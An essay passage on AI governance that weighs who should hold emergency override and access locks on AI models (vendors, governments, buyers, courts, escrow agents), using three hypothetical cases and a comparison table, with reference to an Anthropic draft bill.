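Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He said the draft translated the company's existing proposals for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a draft needn't contain everything a company would ideally want, but he thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a template.

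The draft would correct the faults that Anthropic had just suffered from, through a public process, a single responsible agency and an independent judge. But this would make the government's emergency power slow and narrow. A law could avoid that by letting the department suspend a model immediately for a few days, with the suspension lapsing unless a judge extended it. In June, such a rule would have let the government act on the Friday night and limited the damage from a mistake to about a week.

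### Three hard cases

Three imaginary cases help to compare the possible holders.

Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's files on a Saturday night. The hospital's security team needs an AI model to reverse-engineer the attackers' software, but the team's permission expired on Friday and nobody at the vendor is available to renew it.

**An ally is cut off.** A European electricity company uses an American model to look for flaws in its control systems. During a trade dispute with the company's country, the US government orders the vendor to stop serving that country.

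**The vendor shuts down or changes its policy.** A developer goes bankrupt, or new owners drop its safety locks or stop serving hospitals.

| Who holds the override | Vendor doesn't answer | Ally is cut off | Vendor closes or changes policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | No help | Must obey its government | No protection |
| Vendor's government | Helps if it can operate the lock itself | Causes the problem | Can keep safety rules in force by law |
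| Buyer | Can act at once | Safe only with its own copy | Safe only with its own copy |
| Court | Usually too slow | May delay the cut-off | Can enforce contracts, if there is money left |
| Escrow agent | Helps if on call | Helps if outside Washington's reach | Can keep the service going |
| Two keys | Needs both parties | Either party can refuse | Needs a replacement for the vendor |

The hospital has the best claim to an override of its own. The vendor could give approved customers an emergency extension in advance, which they could switch on for 24 hours without asking anybody. The vendor's system would record every use, and customers who abused the extension would lose it. This arrangement is reasonable for analysing an attacker's software, where a mistake does limited harm. It would be reckless for an ability that could help to make a biological weapon, since a single misuse might be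 disastrous. An override also won't help a customer who relies on a hosted model if the vendor's computers are down.

The electricity company's problem is much harder to solve. The US government might cut off an ally over tariffs or because spies have taken over the ally's electricity company, and the lock would work the same way in either case. The buyer's best protection is to negotiate before it depends on the product, as Israel did with its F-35s, or to keep a less capable open-weight model ready. A promise of 90 days' notice would help in a trade dispute, but the supplier would want an exception for security threats and would decide what counted as one.

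The rule shouldn't be left entirely to the vendor, partly because a vendor can go bankrupt. Its weights might be the most valuable thing it owns, and whoever bought them would hold the key and wouldn't have to vet customers as carefully unless a contract or law required it. A vendor can also change its policy just as suddenly. For a dangerous ability, a law could require any new owner to keep the lock, while an escrow agent or a long notice period could protect honest customers from suddenly losing the service.

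These cases favour dividing the powers. Legislators should set the rule for the most dangerous abilities, since they can bind a vendor's successors and answer to people who aren't its customers. The vendor is best placed to issue most keys, but rejected applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the company. Buyers should have short, recorded exceptions where a mistake would be tolerable. Either the vendor or the government should be able to shut everyone out quickly, but the government should have to justify doing so to a judge within days. None of this would help the electricity company much, because the legislators and the judge would both belong to the country that cut it off.
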